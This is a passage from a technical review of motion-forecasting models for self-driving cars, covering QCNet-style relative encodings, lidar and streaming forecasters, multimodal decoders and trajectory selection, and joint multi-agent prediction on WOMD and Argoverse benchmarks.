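where **x**ⱼ is the token's own vector, *W* is a matrix of learned parameters and the semicolon means that one vector follows the other. The values have the same form. In ordinary attention, a token has one key for all the others. Here it needs a different key for each of them, which would be expensive across a whole scene. QCNet therefore considers only elements within 50 metres.

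*Real-Time Motion Prediction via Heterogeneous Polyline Transformer with Relative Pose Encoding* (2023) describes a related model, HPTR, which stores the detailed description of a polyline, for example a solid yellow line 8 metres long that curves slightly to the right, separately from its position and heading. The description contains far more numbers than the position and heading, and all agents can share it. *MTR++* (Shi, 2023) also replaces MTR's separate coordinate frame for each agent with a shared encoding that uses relative positions.

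The main benefit for a moving car is that the network can reuse earlier computation. Each new time step leaves ten of the previous steps in the 11-step window. If a model uses one coordinate frame per agent, the agent's movement shifts the origin, so every coordinate changes and the network has to recompute the whole window. In QCNet, the vector for where a car was half a second ago remains valid, so the network stores it and computes only the newest state of each agent.

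QCNet has three kinds of attention, across an agent's time steps, between agents and the map, and between agents. For 64 agents, 11 steps and 100 map elements, ignoring the 50-metre limit, a full pass has

64 × 11² + 64 × 11 × 100 + 11 × 64² = 123,200 pairs.

With stored vectors, it has 64 × 11 + 64 × 100 + 64² = 11,200, an eleventh as many. The network can even encode the map before the drive if the map doesn't change.

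Whether relative positions also improve accuracy is harder to establish. These are the average scores on the WOMD test set that Nayakanti and colleagues and Song, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *UniMotion*, list for four models:

| Model | Coordinate frame | minADE | Miss rate | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene Transformer | One for the scene | 0.612 m | 15.6% | 0.279 |
| Wayformer | One per agent | 0.545 m | 12.3% | 0.419 |
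| MTR | One per agent | 0.605 m | 13.5% | 0.413 |
| MTR++ | Relative positions | 0.591 m | 13.0% | 0.433 |

MTR and MTR++ come closest to a fair comparison, and MTR++ scores modestly better. Some of the gain may come from the decoder, which Shi also changed. Scene Transformer and MTR have nearly the same distance error but very different mAP. The difference in mAP probably has more to do with how the two models produce and rank their trajectories than with the frame. Wayformer's scores also benefit from combining three decoders.

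Results on Argoverse 2 are similar. *SHARP* (Prutsch, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for models without ensembling. QCNet and HPTR both use relative positions, but QCNet had a minADE of 0.65 metres and HPTR had 0.73. MTR, which gives each agent its own coordinate frame, also had 0.73. The argument for relative positions is therefore stronger on speed than on accuracy.

QCNet's encoder has become a standard component. *DONUT* (2025) builds on it but changes how the model generates trajectories. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026), also a study of decoders, uses a version that applies attention across time, then to the map, then between agents, and runs this cycle twice.

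### What lidar and cameras can add

Most WOMD forecasters represent a pedestrian as a moving box, which doesn't show whether the person is looking at the traffic. Nayakanti and colleagues say Wayformer lacks such visual cues, as well as the angle of a car's wheels. WOMD now includes some lidar and camera data that could help provide this information.

LiMTR gives MTR the lidar points around each agent it forecasts, ten times a second. Its examples include a pedestrian and a cyclist, whose posture could show in the points but not in a bounding box. MGTR turns lidar points from across the scene into tokens at several levels of detail, then selects tokens by searching ahead of the agent, as it does for the map.

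MGTR, which uses lidar, has an mAP of 0.451 on the WOMD test set, compared with 0.413 for MTR and 0.433 for MTR++. Its minADE of 0.592 metres is better than MTR's but no better than MTR++'s. Lidar may therefore help a model rank possible futures more than it helps it predict exact positions. But the scores don't isolate the effect of lidar, because MGTR also represents the map at several levels of detail, and UniMotion reaches an mAP of 0.453 using only tracks and the map. The scores are also averaged over all three agent types, so they don't show whether lidar improves forecasts for pedestrians and cyclists more than for vehicles.

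Sensor data may be more valuable for things a tracker fails to recognise. WOMD supplies tracks of recognised agents, so a forecaster that uses only these has no token for an object the tracker missed. In *Integrating Specialized and Generic Agent Motion Prediction with Dynamic Occupancy Grid Maps*, Asghar, Rummelhard and colleagues (2026) instead divide the ground into cells. They use lidar to estimate the probability that each cell is free, holds something stationary, holds something moving, or is unknown because the sensors can't see it. They also estimate velocities, and use cameras to mark the cells that contain vehicles.

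Their network predicts how these grids will change and, for each future step, estimates where the contents of each cell came from. This links the forecasts for vehicles and for everything else that moves. On nuScenes and the Woven Planet dataset, the method outperformed the baselines on both. It predicts occupied cells rather than a ranked list of trajectories, so WOMD's scores don't apply to it directly.

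### Streaming over short windows

Benchmarks give a model a fixed length of motion history, five seconds on Argoverse 2, but on the road the length varies. A car that has just emerged from behind a truck may have been visible for half a second, while another has been in view for a minute. A forecaster that needs a long history has to wait before it can predict the new car's motion.

Prutsch and colleagues designed SHARP for this situation. It reads a short window of tracks, typically one second long, and encodes each agent and lane in its own coordinate frame. It then uses attention to combine these encodings with the scene vectors from the previous window, with a learned bias toward vectors from the same agent. Like the endpoint-aware model, it also looks up the map around the ends of its earlier forecasts. During training, SHARP makes each forecast both with and without the stored information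 and learns from both errors.

This double training helps most with agents that have just appeared. With only one second of history on Argoverse 2, it reduced the minFDE from 2.55 to 1.48 metres. With the full five seconds, it raised the minFDE by 0.01 metres, to 1.20.

How SHARP compares with two earlier streaming models, RealMotion and DeMo, depends on the length of the history. With the usual five seconds, DeMo had a minFDE of 1.19 metres and SHARP 1.20. With only the last three seconds before the same moment, DeMo's error rose to 1.78 metres and SHARP's to 1.44, while RealMotion's was 1.65. Both older models read three-second windows and had trained with a fixed number of them. Prutsch and colleagues tested them with a different number without retraining, so the gap partly reflects differences in training.

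They also measured how long the three models take on one NVIDIA RTX 3090, a consumer GPU from 2020:

| Agents to forecast | SHARP | DeMo | RealMotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 33 ms | 35 ms | 44 ms |
| 32 | 35 ms | 49 ms | 79 ms |
| 64 | 57 ms | 88 ms | 140 ms |

If new tracks arrive ten times a second, the forecaster has at most 100 milliseconds before the next update. With 64 agents on this hardware, RealMotion would take longer than that, DeMo would take slightly less, and SHARP would finish 43 milliseconds early. Wayformer's times of 16 and 32 milliseconds aren't comparable with these because Nayakanti and colleagues used different hardware and a different set-up. SHARP's results come from Argoverse and nuScenes, so they don't show how it would score over WOMD's longer horizon.

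### One model for three tasks

UniMotion uses a shared network to predict trajectories, simulate traffic and plan the ego vehicle's path. Song and colleagues cut each track into half-second pieces and replace every piece with the most similar entry in a list of 2,048 typical movements. This shortens a recording of 91 steps to 18 tokens. They replace short pieces of the map in the same way, using a second list of 1,024 entries.

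UniMotion encodes the map first. The agents' tokens then pass through the same three kinds of attention as in QCNet, using relative positions. Past and future tokens go through the same layers, without a separate encoder for the past, and the task determines which tokens may exchange information.

In simulation, each token receives information only from earlier ones, and the network selects the next half-second of movement for all agents, then repeats the process. For prediction, all past tokens can exchange information, and the network outputs the complete future in a single pass, which suits a forecaster in a moving car. To plan, the network first predicts every agent's path, then builds the ego vehicle's path step by step around the others.

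Song and colleagues trained versions on a fifth of the WOMD training data to see whether the tasks help each other. Training for prediction alone gave an mAP of 0.294 and a minADE of 0.667 metres. Adding the simulation task improved these to 0.315 and 0.651 metres. The simulation score for realistic motion barely changed when prediction was added, rising from 0.4884 to 0.4892.

Song and colleagues got the best results by training the shared network further for each task and, for prediction, adding a small decoder that outputs several futures. In the same test, these changes raised the mAP from 0.315 to 0.386, a much larger gain than the one from joint training, but the minFDE worsened slightly, from 1.330 to 1.337 metres. UniMotion's leaderboard score for prediction comes from a version specialised this way, so a car would have to run three sets of weights to get the best published performance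 on all three tasks.

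## How a model produces several possible futures

The decoder has to turn an encoded scene into several distinct trajectories, although each recording shows only one future. If a driver turned left, the recording doesn't show the right turn the driver might have made instead. Decoders differ mainly in how they keep the trajectories distinct and how they learn a probability for each one.

### The output as a mixture

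Most forecasters output a mixture of *K* trajectories. Trajectory *k* has a predicted position *ŷ*ₖ(*t*) at each time step, a spread *S*ₖ(*t*) around that position, and one probability *p*ₖ. The likelihood of a true path *y* is then

*p*(*y*) = Σₖ *p*ₖ ∏ₜ N(*y*(*t*); *ŷ*ₖ(*t*), *S*ₖ(*t*)),

where N is the Gaussian density and ∏ multiplies over the time steps. Because *p*ₖ stays the same at every step, each mode is one complete future.

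MultiPath, Chai and colleagues' forecaster, outputs five numbers for each step of each mode: two for the position, two for the widths and one for the correlation between them. With 16 modes and 30 steps, the network computes 2,400 numbers in a single pass. The formula treats the errors at different steps as independent once the mode is known. This is a simplification, since a car that is ahead of its predicted position after 3 seconds will usually still be ahead after 4.

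### Likelihood and winner-takes-all

The obvious training loss is −log *p*(*y*), which is small when the mixture gives the recorded path a high likelihood. This loss corrects every mode at once, each in proportion to its share of the recording:

*r*ₖ = *p*ₖNₖ / Σⱼ *p*ⱼNⱼ,

where Nₖ is the density that mode *k* assigns to the whole path.

In the fork example, half the drivers end 10 metres to the left of the centre line and half 10 metres to the right. Suppose training starts with two equally probable modes, 0.1 metres to either side of the line, each with a spread of 10 metres. A left-hand recording is assigned 50.5 per cent to the left mode and 49.5 per cent to the right one. It pulls the left mode outwards in proportion to 0.505 × 9.9 = 5.0, while a right-hand recording pulls the same mode back in proportion to 0.495 × 10.1 = 5.0. Because these pulls cancel, and the same happens to the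 right mode, both modes stay near the middle.

Researchers call this mode collapse, and it is the main reason they long avoided the likelihood loss, although Knoche and colleagues have since used that loss successfully. Wu and colleagues give computation as another reason. The classical way to fit a mixture is expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between dividing the recordings among the modes and refitting the modes, and this takes a lot of computation on a large dataset.

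The winner-takes-all loss corrects only the mode *k*\* whose trajectory is closest to the recording:

*L* = −log *p*ₖ\* − Σₜ log N(*y*(*t*); *ŷ*ₖ\*(*t*), *S*ₖ\*(*t*)).

At the fork, training on left-hand recordings now adjusts only the left mode, because it starts 0.2 metres closer to them. The left mode moves to the left-hand road, and the other mode moves to the right-hand one. Minimising the term −log *p*ₖ\* raises the winning mode's probability and lowers the others.

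Winner-takes-all training can also fail because a mode that never wins is never corrected. When Chai and colleagues repeatedly trained a network with five unconstrained modes on their artificial three-way junctions, it ended up using only one or two of the modes. On real driving, increasing the number of trajectories from five to fifteen reduced the same method's minADE only from 0.87 to 0.86 metres. The same increase reduced MultiPath's minADE from 0.58 to 0.46 metres, because MultiPath assigned each mode its own region of possible trajectories before training.

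### Anchor trajectories

MultiPath uses K-means clustering on its training data to find a set of typical paths, called anchors, such as a gentle left turn or a slow stop. K-means starts with *K* centres, assigns each recorded trajectory to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its trajectories, and repeats the last two steps until the centres stop moving. The final centres are the anchors. For each scene, the network outputs a probability for every anchor, along with offsets that adjust the anchor to fit the road.

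During training, the winner is the anchor closest to the recording. Since anchors don't move, each one keeps the same recordings throughout training. On the three-way junctions, MultiPath recovered the true probability of each path. That test was easy, because Chai and colleagues gave it exactly three anchors, computed by averaging samples of the three true paths.

On some datasets, K-means produced many nearly identical anchors for the most common kinds of movement, so for those datasets Chai and colleagues spaced the anchors evenly over the possible trajectories instead. A more basic problem is that the anchors are the same for every scene. *MultiPath++* (2021), which describes Waymo's successor model, points out that most anchors fit any particular scene badly, so a model needs many of them and gives most a low probability. The successor model replaces anchors with learned vectors, one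 per mode, which are trained together with the rest of the network.

### Candidate goals

Much of the uncertainty in a car's trajectory is about where the car will be in a few seconds, because there are few sensible ways to reach any given position. *TNT* (2020), from Waymo and Google, uses this to split forecasting into three steps.

The forecaster first places about 1,000 candidate end points along the lane centres, or on a grid around a pedestrian. A network estimates a probability and a small position correction for each candidate, and the forecaster keeps the 50 most probable. A second network predicts one trajectory to each of them. A third scores the complete trajectories, since a likely end point may have an unlikely path to it. The forecaster then picks trajectories from highest score to lowest, skipping any too close to one it has already picked.

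This method adapts to the road, but it assumes that vehicles stay near mapped lanes. It also allows only one trajectory per candidate, so the result depends on where the candidates lie. *DenseTNT* (Gu, Sun and Zhao, 2021) instead covers the nearby lanes with a fine grid of points and estimates the probability that the vehicle will end at each one, producing a heat map. Reducing the spacing between points from 3 metres to 1 lowered the miss rate on Argoverse from 12.5 to 7.0 per cent, but a further reduction to 0.5 metres brought no improvement.

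DenseTNT then needs to choose six end points from the heat map. If *h*(*c*) is the probability of point *c* and *d*(*G*, *c*) the distance from *c* to the nearest point in a chosen set *G*, the expected final error is

*f*(*G*) = Σ *h*(*c*) *d*(*G*, *c*), summed over all points *c*.

A search algorithm shifts the points in *G* at random and keeps the changes that reduce *f*. It can also minimise the expected miss rate. To avoid running this search in the car, Gu, Sun and Zhao use the search results as training targets for a network that outputs the whole set at once. The targets contain several end points per scene, so the network isn't limited to the single recorded future.

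On Argoverse, this network missed 7.0 per cent of vehicles, compared with 13.3 per cent for a winner-takes-all decoder, but its final error was larger, at 1.37 metres against 1.25. When the researchers aimed to reduce this error instead of misses, it fell to 1.05 metres and the miss rate rose to 9.7 per cent.

A version of DenseTNT won Waymo's 2021 challenge with an mAP of 0.328. Its minADE of 1.04 metres was the worst of the top five, although its final error was slightly lower than the runner-up's. The model evidently predicted end points better than the paths leading to them. Dense candidates also require more computation over longer horizons. On Argoverse, DenseTNT searches lanes within 50 metres, which is enough for a 3-second forecast but not for an 8-second one.

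### MTR's 64 queries

MTR uses far fewer end points, with 64 for each type of agent. According to *Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction* (Demmler, Hartung and colleagues, 2025), MTR gets these "intention points" by applying K-means to the end points of all training trajectories, separately for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. Their positions are fixed relative to the agent. MTR's developers found that these points worked better than a regular eight-by-eight grid.

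Each point becomes a query, a vector that the decoder refines layer by layer. *Transfer Learning Study of Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Predictions* (2024) describes each query as having a fixed part and a moving part. The fixed part encodes the intention point and helps the 64 queries exchange information through attention. The moving part follows the query's current predicted trajectory, and the decoder uses it to look up the map nearby. A query for a distant left turn can therefore collect map details about the side street before the next layer corrects its path. The decoder outputs 64 trajectories, with spreads and probabilities.

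The intention points are the same on a straight motorway and at a crossroads, so many of them lie off the road or in places the vehicle can't reach. *ControlMTR* (2024) instead spaces the points evenly along the lanes the vehicle may legally enter. Demmler and colleagues find the vehicle's lane, trace every legal route it could cover in 8 seconds at 15 mph over the speed limit, and reduce the points on these routes to 64 with K-means.

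Legal routes exclude illegal turns and shortcuts across a forecourt, which are especially important for a planner to anticipate. Demmler and colleagues therefore also tried mixing the new points with MTR's originals, giving the new ones three times the weight. They report better forecasts for vehicles, especially over long horizons. Forecasts for pedestrians and cyclists also improved, even though they still used the old points, so better-placed points can't directly explain all of the gain.

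*EDA* (2023) starts from MTR's points but lets the network shift them to suit each scene. This raised mAP on the WOMD test set from MTR's 0.413 to 0.449. The comparison is fairly direct because EDA builds on MTR and keeps its default settings.

### One mode after another

ModeSeq produces its modes one at a time, so each can depend on the ones before it, whereas MTR's decoder produces them all together. According to *Mode-as-Sequence*, which covers both the original model and its May 2026 extension, the query for mode *k* first attends to modes 1 to *k* − 1 and then to the encoded scene. A small network turns the result into a trajectory and a confidence score. Six such layers refine the sequence, and between layers the model sorts the modes by confidence.

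ModeSeq also replaces the winner-takes-all training rule, which corrects the mode closest to the truth and treats the others as wrong. Its own rule, early-match-takes-all, corrects the earliest mode that counts as a match. Suppose the first mode ends 1.5 metres from the truth and the second 0.5 metres, and both count as matches. ModeSeq corrects the first and treats the second as wrong, which pushes the second towards a different future. If no mode matches, it corrects the closest one, as winner-takes-all does. On WOMD, ModeSeq defines a match by the benchmark's own hit box, and Knoche and colleagues object that this tailors the model to the score.

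ModeSeq's developers tested these changes on the WOMD validation set, with the same encoder throughout:

| Decoder and training rule | mAP | Miss rate | minADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All modes together, winner-takes-all | 0.405 | 15.4% | 0.566 m |
| In sequence, winner-takes-all | 0.409 | 15.0% | 0.556 m |
| In sequence, early-match-takes-all | 0.420 | 14.6% | 0.570 m |

The new rule improved mAP more than the sequence did, but slightly increased the distance error. Sorting the modes between layers was just as important, because mAP fell to 0.408 without it. A poor trajectory early in the sequence can make the modes after it worse.

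The strongest evidence for decoding modes in sequence comes from models trained to output only three modes, where ModeSeq had an mAP of 0.448 and QCNet had 0.416. With six modes, their scores were nearly equal, at 0.451 and 0.445. However, ModeSeq takes 143 milliseconds to produce six modes, about twice as long as QCNet.

The extension, Parallel ModeSeq, computes all modes in one pass and uses a mask to stop each query from attending to later ones. It takes about 48 milliseconds per scene. Because this version sometimes gave a wrong trajectory more confidence than the matching one, its developers added a loss of

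max(0, 0.1 − (*c*\* − *c*ₖ)),

where *c*\* is the confidence of the matching mode and *c*ₖ that of a mode that missed. The loss disappears once the match leads by at least 0.1.

### Starting from noise

Flow matching is a way of generating data that is closely related to the diffusion models behind many image generators. During training, it mixes a recorded trajectory *Y*₁ with random noise *Y*₀:

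*Y*ₜ = (1 − *t*) *Y*₀ + *t* *Y*₁,

where *t* runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recording) and has nothing to do with time on the road. A network learns the direction from the noise to the trajectory, *Y*₁ − *Y*₀. To make a forecast, it starts from fresh noise and follows that direction in one or more steps. Different noise gives different futures, so no anchors are necessary. But each run normally produces one trajectory without a confidence score, and a forecaster may need many runs to find all the likely futures.

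*TrajFlow* describes a network that instead predicts 64 trajectories and their confidence scores in one run, trained with a winner-takes-all loss on the trajectory closest to the true one. Its developers found that when *t* was near 1, the network could come close to the answer by copying its input. For example, if a coordinate has a noise value of −0.4 and a true value of 0.8, the mixture at *t* = 0.9 is already 0.68. To counter this, they built half of the training mixtures from the network's own predictions.

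In a test with a fifth of the training data, going from one step to ten without this remedy raised the minADE from 0.69 to 0.93 metres. With the remedy, the minADE was 0.68 metres for one, five or ten steps, so TrajFlow uses one. This makes it fast, but it's unclear what the flow contributes, because a single step from pure noise works much like an ordinary decoder with noise among its inputs, and the published tests don't include the same network without the noise.

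TrajFlow also learns to rank its trajectories. A separate part of the network gives each one a score *r*, and the loss is −log *P*, where

*P* = ∏ₖ exp(*r*ₖ) / Σⱼ≥ₖ exp(*r*ⱼ)

and the trajectories are numbered from the closest to the truth to the furthest. *P* is the probability of drawing them in exactly that order if higher scores make an earlier draw more likely. For three trajectories with scores of 2, 1 and 0, it is 0.67 × 0.73 × 1 = 0.49. This loss raised mAP from 0.360 to 0.370 in the smaller test. The full model reached 0.460 on the WOMD test set.

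### From 64 trajectories to six

MTR and TrajFlow predict 64 trajectories, but the benchmark accepts only six. To select six, both use non-maximum suppression (NMS), which keeps the most confident trajectory, deletes all others that end within a set distance of it, and repeats this with the rest. Wayformer and MultiPath++ merge similar trajectories instead.

Suppose a car will go straight with a probability of 70 per cent and turn right with 30 per cent. A model has spread the straight path over seven modes, which have a probability of 0.10 each and end 4 metres apart. It has two modes for the right turn, with 0.15 each, ending 1 metre apart. If a planner can use only two trajectories, the methods give different results:

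| Method | Trajectories kept | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Take the most probable | Right, right | 0.15, 0.15 |
| NMS with a 2.5-metre limit | Right, straight | 0.15, 0.10 |
| Merge and add the probabilities | Straight, right | 0.70, 0.30 |

In this example, taking the two most probable modes misses the most likely behaviour. NMS finds both behaviours but ranks the less likely one first, because it discards the probability of the modes it deletes. Merging recovers the right probabilities here, but it can average paths that represent different behaviours, such as the two branches of a fork.

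NMS also needs a suitable distance limit. Gu, Sun and Zhao show one heat map that needs a large limit to avoid near-duplicates and another where a large limit removes a real alternative. Some newer forecasters use a larger limit for longer predicted trajectories. Knoche and colleagues note that this imitates Waymo's hit boxes, which grow with speed.

### Why winner-takes-all gives poor probabilities

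Wu and colleagues argue that splits like the one in this example are a consequence of winner-takes-all training. The logarithm of a Gaussian is a negative squared distance, scaled by the spread, plus terms that don't depend on the predicted position. If the spreads are fixed, the part of the loss that positions the modes therefore adds up the scaled squared distances from each recording to its closest mode. K-means minimises the same kind of sum. Setting the derivative for mode *k* to zero gives

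*ŷ*ₖ = (1/*N*ₖ) Σ *y*ᵢ,

summed over the *N*ₖ recordings closest to that mode. Each mode ends up at the average of its recordings, exactly like a K-means centre.

The derivation applies to a large set of futures from the same scene. Real scenes rarely repeat, so a network can only approximate these averages by treating similar scenes alike. The derivation therefore explains a tendency but can't predict what a given model will do.

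In a toy example, Wu and colleagues drew two-dimensional points from three Gaussian groups and fitted mixtures with more modes than groups. Direct likelihood training made modes collapse onto each other. Winner-takes-all training covered all three groups but split some of them, giving the same result as K-means. The three most probable modes then missed the group with the most points, because that group was split among several modes.

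With 64 modes, a forecaster can split "drive straight" among several modes in the same way, so each receives only a fraction of the probability. If a recording lies near the border between two modes, a shift of a few centimetres can change which single mode is counted as correct. Two almost identical trajectories can therefore receive different probabilities for no good reason.

Wu and colleagues propose two fixes that leave the trained trajectories unchanged. The first is a simple form of merging. It assigns each trajectory to the nearest of *M* centres by end point, moves each centre to the probability-weighted average of its group, and repeats until the centres stop moving. The second is a single step of EM, which calculates the shares *r*ₖ for every training recording and trains a small additional network to predict them as probabilities. For example, if two equally probable modes with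 a spread of 1 metre lie 1 and 1.2 metres from a recorded end point, the EM step gives them labels of 0.55 and 0.45, whereas winner-takes-all training gives them 1 and 0.

They tested merging on three forecasters: Wayformer, EMP (a lightweight model) and MTR-e2e, a variant of MTR. Each predicted 64 trajectories, which the researchers reduced to five. For comparison, they also trained versions that output five directly. The table gives minFDE and miss rate:

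| Model and dataset | Most probable | NMS | Merging | Trained for five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR-e2e, nuScenes | 5.37 m, 62% | 4.44 m, 52% | 2.85 m, 54% | 2.94 m, 51% |
| EMP, nuScenes | 4.86 m, 60% | 4.40 m, 53% | 2.53 m, 51% | 2.45 m, 48% |
| Wayformer, nuScenes | 8.29 m, 71% | 7.02 m, 64% | 3.05 m, 63% | 2.98 m, 58% |
| MTR-e2e, WOMD | 6.34 m, 63% | 5.86 m, 59% | 3.55 m, 60% | 3.39 m, 56% |
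| EMP, WOMD | 9.26 m, 67% | 6.66 m, 63% | 3.86 m, 66% | 3.46 m, 58% |
| Wayformer, WOMD | 10.99 m, 70% | 10.78 m, 68% | 4.97 m, 76% | 3.71 m, 62% |

Merging cut the final error by 36 to 57 per cent compared with NMS, but on WOMD it missed more agents than NMS with all three models. Averaging probably explains both results, since a path in the middle of a group is rarely far from the agent's actual path but may not be close enough to count as a hit.

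The EM step requires a forecaster that outputs spreads, so Wu and colleagues left out EMP. These are the results with NMS, before and after the step:

| Model and dataset | minFDE | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer, nuScenes | 7.02 → 5.09 m | 63.7 → 60.5% |
| MTR-e2e, nuScenes | 4.44 → 3.75 m | 52.1 → 50.0% |
| Wayformer, WOMD | 10.78 → 10.26 m | 68.4 → 75.3% |
| MTR-e2e, WOMD | 5.86 → 5.48 m | 59.1 → 60.3% |

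The new probabilities clearly helped on nuScenes, where the negative log-likelihood of the recorded paths under the five most probable modes fell by 59 per cent for Wayformer and 32 per cent for MTR-e2e. On WOMD, the final error fell by only 5 to 7 per cent, and the miss rate rose. Wu and colleagues report no mAP, so it is unclear whether either repair would raise a model's leaderboard rank.

Their version of NMS may also have been a weak baseline. It deleted only trajectories that ended within 1.2 metres of a better one, while Waymo's hit box for a fast car extends 6 metres ahead and behind. Five trajectories could therefore pass the filter and still cover only a short stretch of one lane. In a different test set-up, Demmler and colleagues' mixed version of MTR had a final error of 3.0 metres at 8 seconds, about half the error of MTR-e2e with NMS in this test.

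Wu and colleagues recommend training a model for the required number of modes when that number is fixed. If the number must stay flexible, they suggest merging when accuracy matters most, and the EM step followed by NMS when speed matters most. Leaderboard results support the first recommendation only in part. Knoche and colleagues list two versions of RMP-YOLO, another WOMD forecaster. The end-to-end version has the lower minFDE, 1.09 metres against 1.17. But the version that filters a larger set of predictions with NMS misses fewer agents, 11.6 per cent against 13.5, and has a much higher soft mAP, 0.467 against 0.383.

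## How the futures of several road users are kept consistent

Suppose cars A and B from the earlier crossing example meet at a four-way stop, where exactly one goes first and each does so half the time. Treating their marginal forecasts as independent gives a 25 per cent chance that both go and a 25 per cent chance that both wait. A joint forecast has only the modes "A first" and "B first", so it rules out both cars going or both waiting.

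Checking every combination of futures is practical only for a few agents. With six predicted futures each, two agents have 6 × 6 = 36 combinations, but the 40 agents in a crowded WOMD scene have 6⁴⁰, or about 10³¹. A joint forecaster therefore has to find the few consistent combinations without listing every possible one.

### Pairing finished forecasts

The simplest method forecasts each of two agents separately, multiplies the confidence scores for all 36 pairs of forecasts, and keeps the six pairs with the highest products. Ettinger and colleagues used it to score their marginal baselines on the interactive split, and Ngiam and colleagues did the same with a marginal version of Scene Transformer. According to *MotionLM*, MTR also multiplies marginal probabilities to produce joint forecasts.

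The products can rank the futures badly. Suppose car A usually arrives slightly earlier at the four-way stop, so it goes first 70 per cent of the time:

| Outcome | True probability | Product of marginals |
|---|---|---|
| A goes, B waits | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Both go | 0 | 0.21 |
| Both wait | 0 | 0.21 |
| B goes, A waits | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Forecasting each road user separately can make impossible combinations look likely. Suppose two cars meet at a junction and one always waits while the other goes. Car A goes first 70 per cent of the time and car B 30 per cent. Multiplying the cars' separate probabilities gives 49 per cent to A going first, 21 per cent each to "both go" and "both wait", and only 9 per cent to B going first. Removing pairs of forecasts that collide eliminates "both go" but leaves "both wait" in second place.

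In *JFP*, Luo, Park and colleagues (2022) tested such a filter on WOMD scenes with up to 40 agents. The top-ranked paths from MultiPath++, which forecasts each agent separately, had an average of 0.99 overlaps per scene, compared with 0.75 with the filter. However, for pairs of agents that came within 10 metres of each other, the joint minFDE was higher with the filter, at 1.23 metres compared with 1.00 for MultiPath++. A strict ban on contact probably discards some pairs of paths that are nearly right but touch briefly.

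### One agent acts, the other reacts

The probability of a joint future can also be split into two steps:

*p*(A, B) = *p*(A) × *p*(B | A).

M2I, a forecaster from 2022, uses this split. It labels one agent the influencer and the other the reactor, forecasts the influencer alone, and then forecasts the reactor separately for each of the influencer's possible paths. At the four-way stop, it would give A a 50 per cent chance of going. It would then forecast that B waits if A goes and goes if A waits, so no combination has both cars in the junction.

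M2I depends on assigning the roles correctly. When two cars wait at a four-way stop, for example, neither is clearly the influencer until one moves. *SSL-Interactions* (2024) points out that M2I needs an additional network to assign the roles for every forecast, which can introduce errors and may not scale well to many interacting agents.

*FJMP* (2022) extends the idea to larger groups by drawing arrows from influencers to reactors, without loops, and forecasting the agents in that order. In a queue, the first car influences the second and the second influences the third. In scenes from Argoverse 2 where one car turns left across another's path, FJMP identified the turning car as the reactor and forecast its turn correctly, while a version without the arrows predicted that the car would hold back too long. But errors in an influencer's forecast can carry over to the reactor's. In other scenes,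 FJMP drew the arrows correctly but predicted the wrong path for the influencer, which made its forecast for the reactor wrong too.

### Scoring pairs on a graph

JFP, the forecaster by Luo and colleagues at Waymo, does not assign roles. It starts with six trajectories per agent from MultiPath++ and learns a penalty for each pair of trajectories that do not fit together. The total penalty, or energy, of a combination *s* is

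*E*(*s*) = − Σᵢ log *q*(*s*ᵢ) + Σ *E*ᵢⱼ(*s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ),

where *q*(*s*ᵢ) is the marginal probability of agent *i*'s trajectory, *E*ᵢⱼ is the learned penalty, and the second sum covers all connected pairs of agents. The probability of the combination is proportional to exp(−*E*).

In the original four-way stop, all four outcomes start with a probability of 0.25. If the network assigns a penalty of 5 to "both go" and "both wait" and no penalty to the other two, the probabilities of the first two are multiplied by exp(−5), or 0.0067. After the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, "both go" and "both wait" have 0.3 per cent each, and "A first" and "B first" have 49.7 per cent each.

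Connecting every pair of 40 agents requires only 780 × 36 = 28,080 penalties. JFP usually needs far fewer, because it connects two agents only if their most probable paths come close to each other. It then finds good combinations of trajectories through three rounds of message passing. Each round updates every trajectory's score according to how well it fits with the trajectories of connected agents.

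JFP learns its penalties by maximising the probability of the recorded joint futures, with no rule against collisions. On the interactive validation set, it reduced the share of scenes where the two top-ranked paths collide from 6.4 per cent for MultiPath++ to 3.0 per cent. The joint minADE fell from 1.00 to 0.87 metres and the miss rate from 54 to 42 per cent. Starting from Wayformer, collisions fell more, from 6.1 to 1.7 per cent, but mAP rose only from 0.16 to 0.17, so making two paths compatible evidently doesn't always help a model rank the right pair first.

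Larger groups remain difficult. In the test with up to 40 agents, JFP reduced overlaps from 0.99 to 0.79 per scene. Connecting every pair of agents gave a worse result, 0.92, which Luo and colleagues attribute to message passing being less accurate in such a dense graph. They also warn against judging a forecaster by overlaps alone, since predicting that no agent moves would produce none.

JFP is also limited to choosing among existing trajectories. If B would slow down slightly to let A merge, but none of B's six marginal trajectories includes this, the penalty cannot add it.

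### Training on whole-scene futures

A forecaster can instead learn joint futures from the start. Ettinger and colleagues tried this in 2021 with an LSTM that received neither the map nor the traffic lights. They trained one version to forecast each agent separately and another to forecast both together, with a shared confidence score for each pair of paths. These are the joint scores for vehicles on the interactive validation set:

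| Training | minADE at 3 s | at 5 s | at 8 s | mAP at 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.65 m | 1.66 m | 4.16 m | 0.01 |
| Joint | 0.65 m | 1.59 m | 3.81 m | 0.03 |

The joint version's advantage grows with time, as expected if drivers need a few seconds to react to each other. But the joint version also received information about the second agent that the marginal one lacked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of joint training. Giving a marginal LSTM information about the other agents lowered its error at 8 seconds to 2.89 metres, a much larger improvement than joint training brought.

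Ngiam and colleagues made a fairer comparison of marginal and joint training with Scene Transformer, because they could switch between the two by changing only the loss. The network outputs six futures, each with a path for every agent. Suppose the errors for agents A and B are 1 and 6 metres in future 1, and 4 and 2 metres in future 2. Marginal training corrects each agent's best path, so it adjusts A in future 1 and B in future 2. Joint training adds up the errors in each future, giving 7 and 6 metres, and corrects both agents in future 2 because its total is lower. This trains the network to output futures in which all the agents' paths can happen together.

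On the interactive validation set, joint training reduced minADE at 8 seconds from 2.04 to 1.72 metres for pairs of vehicles, and from 1.62 to 1.38 metres for pairs with a pedestrian. For vehicle pairs, the miss rate fell from 54 to 49 per cent and mAP stayed at 0.11.

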